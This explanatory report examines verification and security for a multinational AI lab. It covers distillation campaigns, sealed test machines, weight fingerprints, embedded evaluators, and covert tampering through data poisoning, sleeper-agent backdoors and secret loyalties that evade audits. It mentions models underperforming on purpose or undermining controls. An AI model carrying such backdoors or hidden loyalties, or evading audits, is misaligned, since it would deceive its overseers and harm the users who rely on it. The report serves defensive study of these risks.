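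A full copy gives a member the most freedom to investigate, but the member still can't tell whether the other members are running the same model.

### Distillation through ordinary questions

A member allowed only to query the model could still reproduce some of its abilities by training its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

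In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models without permission. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

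The companies mainly sought skills in coding, reasoning and using software tools. DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers against a marking scheme. The grades could guide the training of DeepSeek's own model, so even very short outputs can be worth collecting.

These are Anthropic's own findings, and Lichtenberg (2026) presents them as accusations in a long-running debate over the line between industry practice and fraud. Anthropic also uses them to argue for export controls. The number of exchanges measures the size of the campaigns, not how much the rival models improved.

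On average, each account made only about 700 exchanges, so a limit per account would have caught little. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by signs such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and many variations of the same request. A member of a joint lab wouldn't need false accounts, because its ministries could spread the questions through their normal work. To look for suspicious patterns, the lab would have to study questions that governments would want to keep private.

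An egress limit designed to protect the weights wouldn't help much either. A connection of one megabit per second would take 93 days to carry a terabyte of weights, but about nine days to carry 16 million answers of 1,000 words each.

A cap on requests would work better, but it would also weaken the inspection. A random search for a one-in-10-million behaviour would take about 30 million requests, nearly twice as many as the three alleged campaigns made in total. The lab could allow such a search if the answers stayed on its own machines and inspectors took home only their conclusions.

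### How to check a warhead without seeing its design

Nuclear arms inspectors face a similar problem. They can confirm that a container holds a warhead by measuring the radiation it emits, but a detailed measurement would also reveal secrets of the design. From the 1990s, American and Russian specialists worked with the IAEA on information barriers to prevent this. A detector inside a sealed box takes the measurement, and a simple computer compares it with agreed thresholds, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. The inspector sees only a green or red light.

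The host may fear that the box stores the measurement, and the inspectors may fear that the host has rigged it to show green. One remedy is for the host to supply several identical boxes. The inspectors pick one at random to use and another to take apart. The one they use stays with the host afterwards.

In a 2014 *Nature* paper, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a zero-knowledge test for nuclear warheads, one that proves a claim is true without revealing anything else. It compares a suspect warhead with one that the inspectors already believe is genuine, perhaps because they picked it at random from a deployed missile.

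The inspectors fire neutrons through each warhead at a set of detectors. Suppose a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons reach a particular detector. The host secretly loads that detector beforehand with a count of 700, so the total comes to 1,000. It loads every other detector so that its total also comes to 1,000. A genuine warhead therefore produces 1,000 everywhere, apart from random variation, and the inspectors learn nothing about its shape. If a fake lets 400 neutrons reach the first detector, that detector shows 1,100.

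The host could try to cheat by loading one set of detectors to suit a fake. But the inspectors decide at random which set goes with which warhead, so they have a 50 percent chance of putting the rigged set behind the genuine one, which would produce the wrong totals. After five rounds with newly loaded detectors, a cheating host would have about a 3 percent chance (1/2⁵) of going undetected. The 2014 paper tested the idea in computer simulations, and a later experiment used metal cubes instead of warheads.

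The method confirms only that two objects match. Members could use it to check that a model is the same as one they have already approved, but they would need some other way to decide whether to approve a model in the first place.

### A yes-or-no test in a sealed machine

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes an information barrier for AI. The lab and the member first agree on the test program. The lab loads its encrypted weights into a trusted execution environment, and the member loads its encrypted questions. The hardware confirms that it is running the agreed program. Neither side sees the other's inputs, and the environment releases only the agreed result.

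Suppose the member supplies 1,000 tests, each of which the model passes or fails. If the machine releases every result, 1,000 bits leave the building. If it releases only the number of passes, there are 1,001 possible totals, so at most about 10 bits (log₂ 1,001) leave. If it releases only whether the model passed at least 990 tests, one bit leaves.

A thief who got 1,000 bits a day would need about 22 million years to collect a one-terabyte model, but one day's bits could hold 125 characters of text, enough to describe a useful training trick. The test program handles the weights directly, so a member that hid malicious code in it could encode the model's number of layers in a pattern of passes and failures. If each run returned only one bit, the member would have to repeat the test many times, and the lab could limit the repeats. The machine should also report at a fixed time, because a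 program able to finish at any of 1,024 distinguishable times could leak another 10 bits.

A member that receives only a single pass-or-fail bit can't know whether a failed model made 11 trivial mistakes or 11 dangerous ones. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests a middle course, in which evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. Reporting the results for 20 claims would take only 20 bits, and the member would know which ones had failed.

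### Proving that the tested model is the one in use

A cryptographic commitment makes it harder for a lab to pass every test with one model and then run another. The lab puts the weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, often 256 bits long. Changing even one number in the file almost certainly changes the fingerprint, and nobody can practically recover the weights from the fingerprint.

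The lab would give members the fingerprint before the test. The machine that runs the test would recalculate it from the weights it had loaded, as would each machine that later ran the model. If the fingerprints match, the weights are identical. Protected hardware has to calculate and sign the fingerprint, because otherwise an operator could report the approved one while running different weights.

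Models with the same weights can behave differently. As OpenAI explains, a model's performance also depends on its "harness", the surrounding software that gives it tools and keeps track of information. Someone could add an instruction to favour one government without changing the weights. The lab would therefore have to include the harness and standing instructions in the fingerprint, and give members a new fingerprint after every update.

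Developers often change models between outside testing and release. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests secure audit trails that could show that a new version differs from the tested one by only a few changes. But a small change could still be important, so members would need to agree on which changes require a new test.

### Which methods work at frontier scale

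Developers of frontier models already give outsiders written evidence, access to unreleased models and raw reasoning, and desks in their offices. Calculating a fingerprint for a terabyte of weights is also routine. It is harder to build a sealed test that two hostile states would both trust. In November 2024 the protected mode on NVIDIA's H100 chips worked only with a single chip, but a frontier model needs many. Protected hardware has improved since then, but nobody appears to have publicly shown the complete procedure working on a frontier model between governments that distrust each other.

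The procedures, like the chips, need work. Gekker and colleagues ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh among priorities in AI security.

Until the hardware is ready, inspectors could live at a data centre and have limited communication with their home countries. The founders could also build a data centre that they all trusted to keep secrets, though each would still have to confirm that the right model had arrived there. In the longer term, they might jointly build an AI inspector that examines the weights and reports only its conclusions, but they would have to agree that nobody had tampered with the inspector.

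None of this improves the tests. A model may perform badly on purpose, and whether any test can reliably find a hidden backdoor is a separate problem.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same, with "employee-like access" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

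Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator six days later. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would lead the work, and that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

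Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six people have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly criticise the redactions without revealing what they cover.

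Even this team can't normally see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears that details of the architecture could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share them when the need is strong enough. The team also can't share its work with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. A joint lab could require a similar barrier between each country's inspectors and its AI programme, but would find it much harder to check that a government respected it.

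OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error, and Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests in a six-week pilot, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them.

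Apollo's terms are considerably stricter than METR's at Anthropic. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not solely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

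Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more employees and that it expected the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge. He is right on the published terms, since an employee would hardly need permission to talk to most colleagues.

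Rules against leaking can also discourage staff from warning inspectors. By October OpenAI had dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. A joint lab would need to specify in advance what staff may tell an inspector, so that neither spies nor managers could exploit unclear rules.

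### One joint team or nine national ones

Governments have tried both separate and joint testing. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's work with a government institute in each country, and Bucknall and colleagues note that the two countries' AI safety institutes have also tested models together. But the United States and Britain are close allies, so neither example shows how rivals would behave.

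A government would trust its own inspectors most. But if each of the nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal sent six people, 54 inspectors would have access to the model. If each inspector independently had a 0.5 percent chance of being a thief, the chance of at least one thief would be about 24 percent, compared with about 6 percent for a joint team of 12. The real difference could be larger, because a national team works for its government and would normally report everything it learned.

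A joint team would be cheaper to guard, and its inspectors could watch each other. But a founder would have to accept conclusions reached partly by foreigners, and a powerful member might place its own people in the most useful jobs, as the United States reportedly did in UNSCOM. Smaller founders might also lack an expert who could recognise a misleading explanation.

The founders could combine the two approaches. A team of 12, with at least one person from each founder, would study the weights and training records on site. Each inspector could send home only a signed yes or no on the agreed safety claims, and any who voted no could demand another test. Each government would also write its own secret questions and receive the result from a sealed machine, without sending more people into the building.

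With long postings, fewer inspectors would go home knowing the lab's methods, but each would have more time to learn them. The lab could offer inspectors permanent jobs afterwards, though their governments might then doubt whether they would ever vote no.

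## Covert tampering with a jointly trained model

A member state that wanted an advantage over its partners might gain more by altering the joint model than by stealing it, since theft would only give it the same model its partners have. Tampering could leave the other members' ministries, armies and companies relying on a system that secretly favoured that state. The state could keep using the model itself because it would know when to distrust the answers.

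In Forethought's project, a member that lost a vote on the model's values could also try to secretly train in the ones it wanted. Under Forethought's draft treaty, a model counts as secure only if nobody can realistically alter it to make it unsafe, but the treaty defines safety as minimising the risk of losing control of AI and refusing to help rogue actors cause catastrophes. A model that slanted its advice on chip exports towards Japan would still count as safe, so the other members would have to rely on the treaty's separate constraints against loyalty to one country.

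*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. The crudest subversion is a general political slant, which testers can find by asking enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because the hidden behaviour appears only in response to a chosen trigger. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to favour one state, group or person. In its most advanced form, the model would look for its own opportunities to help. Banerjee and Aarne judged in June 2026 that models could not yet scheme for someone else in this way, but might be able to soon.

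### Where a change could get in

Poisoning a model doesn't always require an insider. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned from it in training. According to Banerjee and Aarne, users could then get past the model's safeguards. But an outsider can't be sure that planted text will get through the lab's filters. An insider may be able to study the filters first, and can also access the private data that developers use for later fine-tuning.

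| Stage | What someone could change | Who could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training data | The documents the model learns from | Anyone who publishes on the web; data suppliers; members that contribute datasets; the lab's data staff |
| Data filters | The rules for discarding documents | The engineers who write the filters |
| Training code | Which data the model sees and how it learns from them | Training engineers and their managers |
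| Later fine-tuning | The examples and ratings that shape the model's conduct | Fine-tuning researchers; contractors who write or rate answers |
| Evaluation | Tests, scores and reports, to hide an earlier change | Testers and the managers who approve releases |
| Deployment | The weights in use or the standing instructions around them | Operators at each data centre and, through them, the host state |

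Crude edits to finished weights are fairly easy to spot because the lab can compare the weights with earlier saved versions. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about someone training a poisoned version separately and swapping it in.

If American companies did the training for Forethought's project, Americans would probably hold most of the jobs with access to the training code and fine-tuning. Other members would have better access to the data they contributed and the data centres they hosted. Seniority matters too, since an executive can often override a security rule and call the exception a business need.

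### How few documents a simple backdoor needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this at a larger scale than anyone had before. The team, drawn mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models were generally trained on proportionally more text. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each containing ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, and then produce gibberish.

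The attack worked on every size of model with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. Those 250 documents were only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison. The number of poisoned examples was also the most important factor when the team fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger, even after they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

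*SilentCall* (2026) reports the same pattern for a backdoor much closer to espionage. An AI agent gave its users normal answers, but whenever the system date was in 2026, it also sent out their login credentials.

Filters offer limited protection against poisoned documents. If a filter caught 99.9 percent of them, an attacker would have to plant 250,000 instead of 250. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that 250,000 documents would still be only about three millionths of the text used to train a very large model.

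But 250 documents might not be enough to install a loyalty. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that normally follows, and further training on clean text gradually weakened one of them. They also chose very simple behaviours. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) taught a model to respond to a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence with fewer than 900 examples, but a narrow loyalty to one politician took about 60,000 training conversations, including examples of when not to act on it. That many conversations are much harder to hide from colleagues than a few hundred documents.

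### Backdoors that survive safety training

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment with models that behaved helpfully in tests but became harmful when given an ordinary-looking cue. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the current year appearing in a model's instructions as an example of such a cue. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* persisted through safety training, and training the models on prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour could hide the backdoors instead of removing them.

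Later results are more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that simple probes of a model's internal activity detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The probes scored above 99 percent on a measure where guessing scores 50 percent, and some worked without any examples of the trigger. A specialised form of training also made it easier to remove backdoors whose triggers the defenders did not know.

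These tests used models with one planted, clearly harmful response. A probe that detects when an agent is about to do something harmful might not detect when it is about to give slightly biased advice. Lamerton and Roger also note that nobody has established whether the probes work on deceptive models that have undergone adversarial training.

### Auditors who don't know what to look for

In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, one group trained a hidden objective into a model, and other teams with different levels of access tried to discover it. According to Lamerton and Roger, methods that analysed the model's internals could recover the objective, while direct questioning never did under realistic conditions. Analysing the internals requires access to the weights or to the model's internal calculations, so a member of a joint lab that could only query the model would be at a serious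 disadvantage. Teams in such an exercise also have good reason to suspect a hidden objective, which a lab checking an ordinary release lacks.

Lamerton and Roger's own experiment is closer to what a joint lab would fear. They fine-tuned models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour a particular politician. If a user expressed extreme views that could benefit the politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. It did this in about 70 percent of the relevant test conversations, but in at most 1 percent of conversations about a different politician. It behaved normally on other subjects.

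The researchers then tried five ways of questioning the models. None exposed a secret loyalty when the auditors knew only that a model might have one, or when they also knew which situation activated it. When the auditors knew whom the loyalty served, the best method exposed it in 17 percent of attempts on one model. The rate was about 3 percent or less for versions trained on poisoned examples mixed with much more ordinary data.

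An auditor could do better than these percentages suggest by asking the same question many times, since one genuine hit is enough. But Lamerton and Roger confirmed their hits by comparing them with the loyalty they had planted, and a real auditor would have no known loyalty to compare against.

A joint lab's auditors would at least have a short list of likely beneficiaries. With nine founders and 200 sensitive subjects, they would have 1,800 combinations to test. At 20 conversations each, the tests would take 36,000 conversations, which a frontier lab could run. But if each combination had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the auditors would get about 18 false leads. The trigger might also be something other than a subject. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) concerns backdoors that respond to who is speaking, and describes others that respond to several short strings scattered through a conversation.

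Checking the training data worked better than questioning the models. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate random samples of 100 conversations for how concerning they were. When one in eight training examples was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, three conversations got the worst rating, and one of them was poisoned. These are small numbers, and encouragement of violence is much easier to notice than a slight preference in trade advice.

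A skilled tamperer could also disguise the data. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to remove the poisoned examples even though it had been given an exact description of the attack. In another kind of attack, the model learns both the trigger and the bad behaviour from harmless-looking examples that contain neither.

### Looking inside the model

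Microsoft's scanner *Trigger in the Haystack* tries to extract poisoned examples that a model has memorised, then reconstructs the trigger from them. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with simple backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The largest of these models had only 14 billion parameters, so the results don't show that the scanner could certify a frontier model. If a model learned a loyalty from thousands of varied examples, there might also be no single memorised text to recover.

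In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of memorised data when they tried the scanner's approach on their own backdoor. They instead take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. Since these prompts don't include the trigger, the clean model never learns the hidden behaviour, and the two models diverge when a prompt comes close to the trigger.

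One of the suspect models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user was obsessively enthusiastic about Harry Potter. The method ranked groups of test prompts by how suspicious they were. On a scale where a perfect top ten scores 1 and a random order scored about 0.01, it scored 0.74 for this model and 0.34 for a reconstruction of a sleeper agent. An attacker who knew about the method could not hide the backdoor from it without weakening the backdoor.

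The test somewhat favored the method, because the researchers made sure the prompts included a few subjects close to the triggers. The method also needs a clean model for comparison. A joint frontier model would probably differ from any public model on many difficult subjects simply because it was more capable, and a planted loyalty could go unnoticed among those differences.

Finding traces of a trigger inside a model may not be enough to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) identified internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, but those features did not necessarily control the models' behavior.

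### Backdoors that no practical test could find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, a theoretical paper from 2022, describes two ways to build a backdoor that is provably hard to detect. The first uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The tamperer adds a signature check to the model. If an input carries a valid signature, the model gives the answer the tamperer wants, and otherwise it works normally. An auditor who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to see any difference. The proof assumes that forging one is infeasible, an assumption that secure internet connections also rely on.

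An auditor who could read the weights might notice the signature check. The second construction is meant to stay hidden even from that auditor, but the proof covers only certain simple models that use random numbers in training. The tamperer picks numbers that look random but conceal a pattern. To find the pattern, an auditor would have to solve a mathematical problem that researchers believe is intractable.

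The second proof does not cover the large transformer networks behind today's language models. It also requires the tamperer to control the random numbers, but the members of a joint lab could prevent that by generating the numbers together. Researchers are still working out how far such results extend. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) cites one later paper on statistically undetectable backdoors in deep networks and another titled *Training-based backdoors are not cryptographic*. If that title is right, a backdoor installed through ordinary training would lack this kind of mathematical protection, though it could still be very hard to find.

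### Checking how the lab made the model

Because tests of a finished model can miss a hidden loyalty, members would also want evidence about its training. They could start by recording where every piece of data came from. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for holding all outside data in a separate area until automated checks have cleared it, with people reviewing whatever the checks flag. A joint lab should treat data from its own members in the same way. However, the standard states that even the best available detection is insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

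For text written by AI, the record should include the name of the model that wrote it. Experiments on "subliminal learning" have shown that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to that trait, provided that the model trained on the data shares the same base model. A member with a copy of the joint model could therefore be an especially risky supplier of training data.

These records conflict with the members' need to keep their own secrets. A defence ministry might offer valuable documents but refuse to let foreigners read them. The lab could reject data that only one country had checked, or use it only in a separate version of the model for that country.

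The lab could also require staff from at least two member states to approve every change to the data, code, filters and deployed weights. Rotating which reviewers work together would make collusion harder. But reviewers have to understand a change to judge it, so they would learn methods that the lab's compartments were supposed to keep from them. They might also start approving changes without much thought if they had to review hundreds a day.

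The same problem is worse for the data filters. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping the filters secret, so that attackers cannot design data to pass them, and dividing the work so that no insider knows every filter. They acknowledge that this slows the work and concentrates power in the few people who understand the whole system. If those people all came from one country, the other countries could not tell whether the filters let through data that country had poisoned.

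To test the filters without reading them, each member could secretly add some harmful examples that the filters should catch. It would have to deposit a sealed list of these examples beforehand, so that a member caught planting real poison couldn't claim it was a test.

### Signed logs and repeated training

A signed log would record who changed what, who approved it and which version of the model resulted. The full log would reveal the lab's methods, so it should stay on site. Each member could instead keep a cryptographic fingerprint of every day's entries and use it to detect any later changes to them.

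Saving the model after every training step would make the record more complete, but 100,000 copies of a one-terabyte model would take up 100 petabytes, and a thief could steal any one of them. A lab would probably save the model much less often and keep the data and settings needed to reconstruct the steps in between.

Auditors could then repeat parts of the training to check that the recorded data and code produce the recorded model. Repeating the whole run would double the cost, but they could instead repeat a random 5 percent of its segments. If someone had secretly changed one segment, the auditors would have a 5 percent chance of repeating it. If the person had changed 20, the chance of repeating at least one would be 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰).

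Repeating the training would catch someone who used unrecorded data or swapped the weights, but it would miss poison in data the lab had already approved, because the new run would reproduce the backdoor. Large training runs are also not exactly repeatable at present, so auditors would have to tolerate small differences in the results, and a tamperer might be able to hide a change within them.

### Rival audit teams

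Members could assign these checks to two teams from countries that distrust each other, since each would have a strong motive to find what the other side had hidden. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that an AGI project keep its internal auditors and risk monitors separate from the people who manage the risks. She also proposes letting staff raise concerns through a representative who protects their anonymity, which would help someone who suspected a colleague from their own country.

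Giving rival teams only a small sample of the data, filters and training code would better protect the lab's methods, but the teams would be more likely to miss tampering in the rest. The lab could let both teams choose their own samples and study them on site.

Members could also compare the joint model's answers with those of a model from another developer. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy AI from several companies for this reason. Forethought's plan would make such comparisons difficult, because its members would agree to ban frontier training outside the project. The only other models available might be older or come from countries that had not joined. Whatever model they used, members could limit the damage by monitoring its work and not letting it act alone on sensitive tasks.

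### Error, sabotage or a framed rival

A flaw could come to light long after training. In a fictional scenario by Banerjee and Aarne, an American company discovers in the ninth month of a coding agent's use that the agent has been adding security weaknesses to software. Nobody can tell the safe code from the poisoned, so companies and the government have to rewrite years of infrastructure. In a joint lab, every member could face such a repair bill and would want to know whom to blame.

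If German officials noticed that the model recommended British suppliers too often, the bias could have several causes. The training data might contain more English-language praise of British companies. Britons who rated the model's answers might have honestly preferred British suppliers. Someone might have planted the bias to help Britain, or another state might have planted it to get Britain expelled.

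Lamerton and Roger's experiment shows how easily an unaltered model can appear to have been tampered with. When auditors knew the politician and the activating situation, the altered version of the smallest model produced loyal-looking behaviour in 40 percent of audits, while the unaltered version did so in 70 percent. There were only 20 audits of each version, but a lab without a clean version for comparison could easily have accused someone of planting the behaviour.

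The tampering may also appear to benefit the wrong party. When the researchers left out the examples that taught a model when not to act, it also favoured other politicians in 19 percent of tests, mostly ones similar to the intended politician. A model badly trained to be loyal to New Zealand might therefore seem to favour Australia.

Logs could narrow the search, but they only show which account was used, and an intelligence service may have stolen a colleague's password. Methods for tracing a model's behaviour to particular training examples are still underdeveloped. If auditors can't reproduce a training run, they may be unable to rule out foul play. A state that wanted to frame a rival could exploit these gaps by planting a fairly obvious bias through a stolen account and then reporting it.

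Members should therefore be able to withdraw a suspect model quickly without first agreeing on a culprit. Penalties should require evidence linking the change to a person and that person to a government, such as payments or instructions, since the direction of the bias alone proves very little. Punishing every mistaken accusation would discourage honest warnings, so the lab could instead ask auditors to register their tests in advance and explain how they found the flaw. A team that went straight to an obscure trigger, when others had searched for months without finding it, might already have known where it was.
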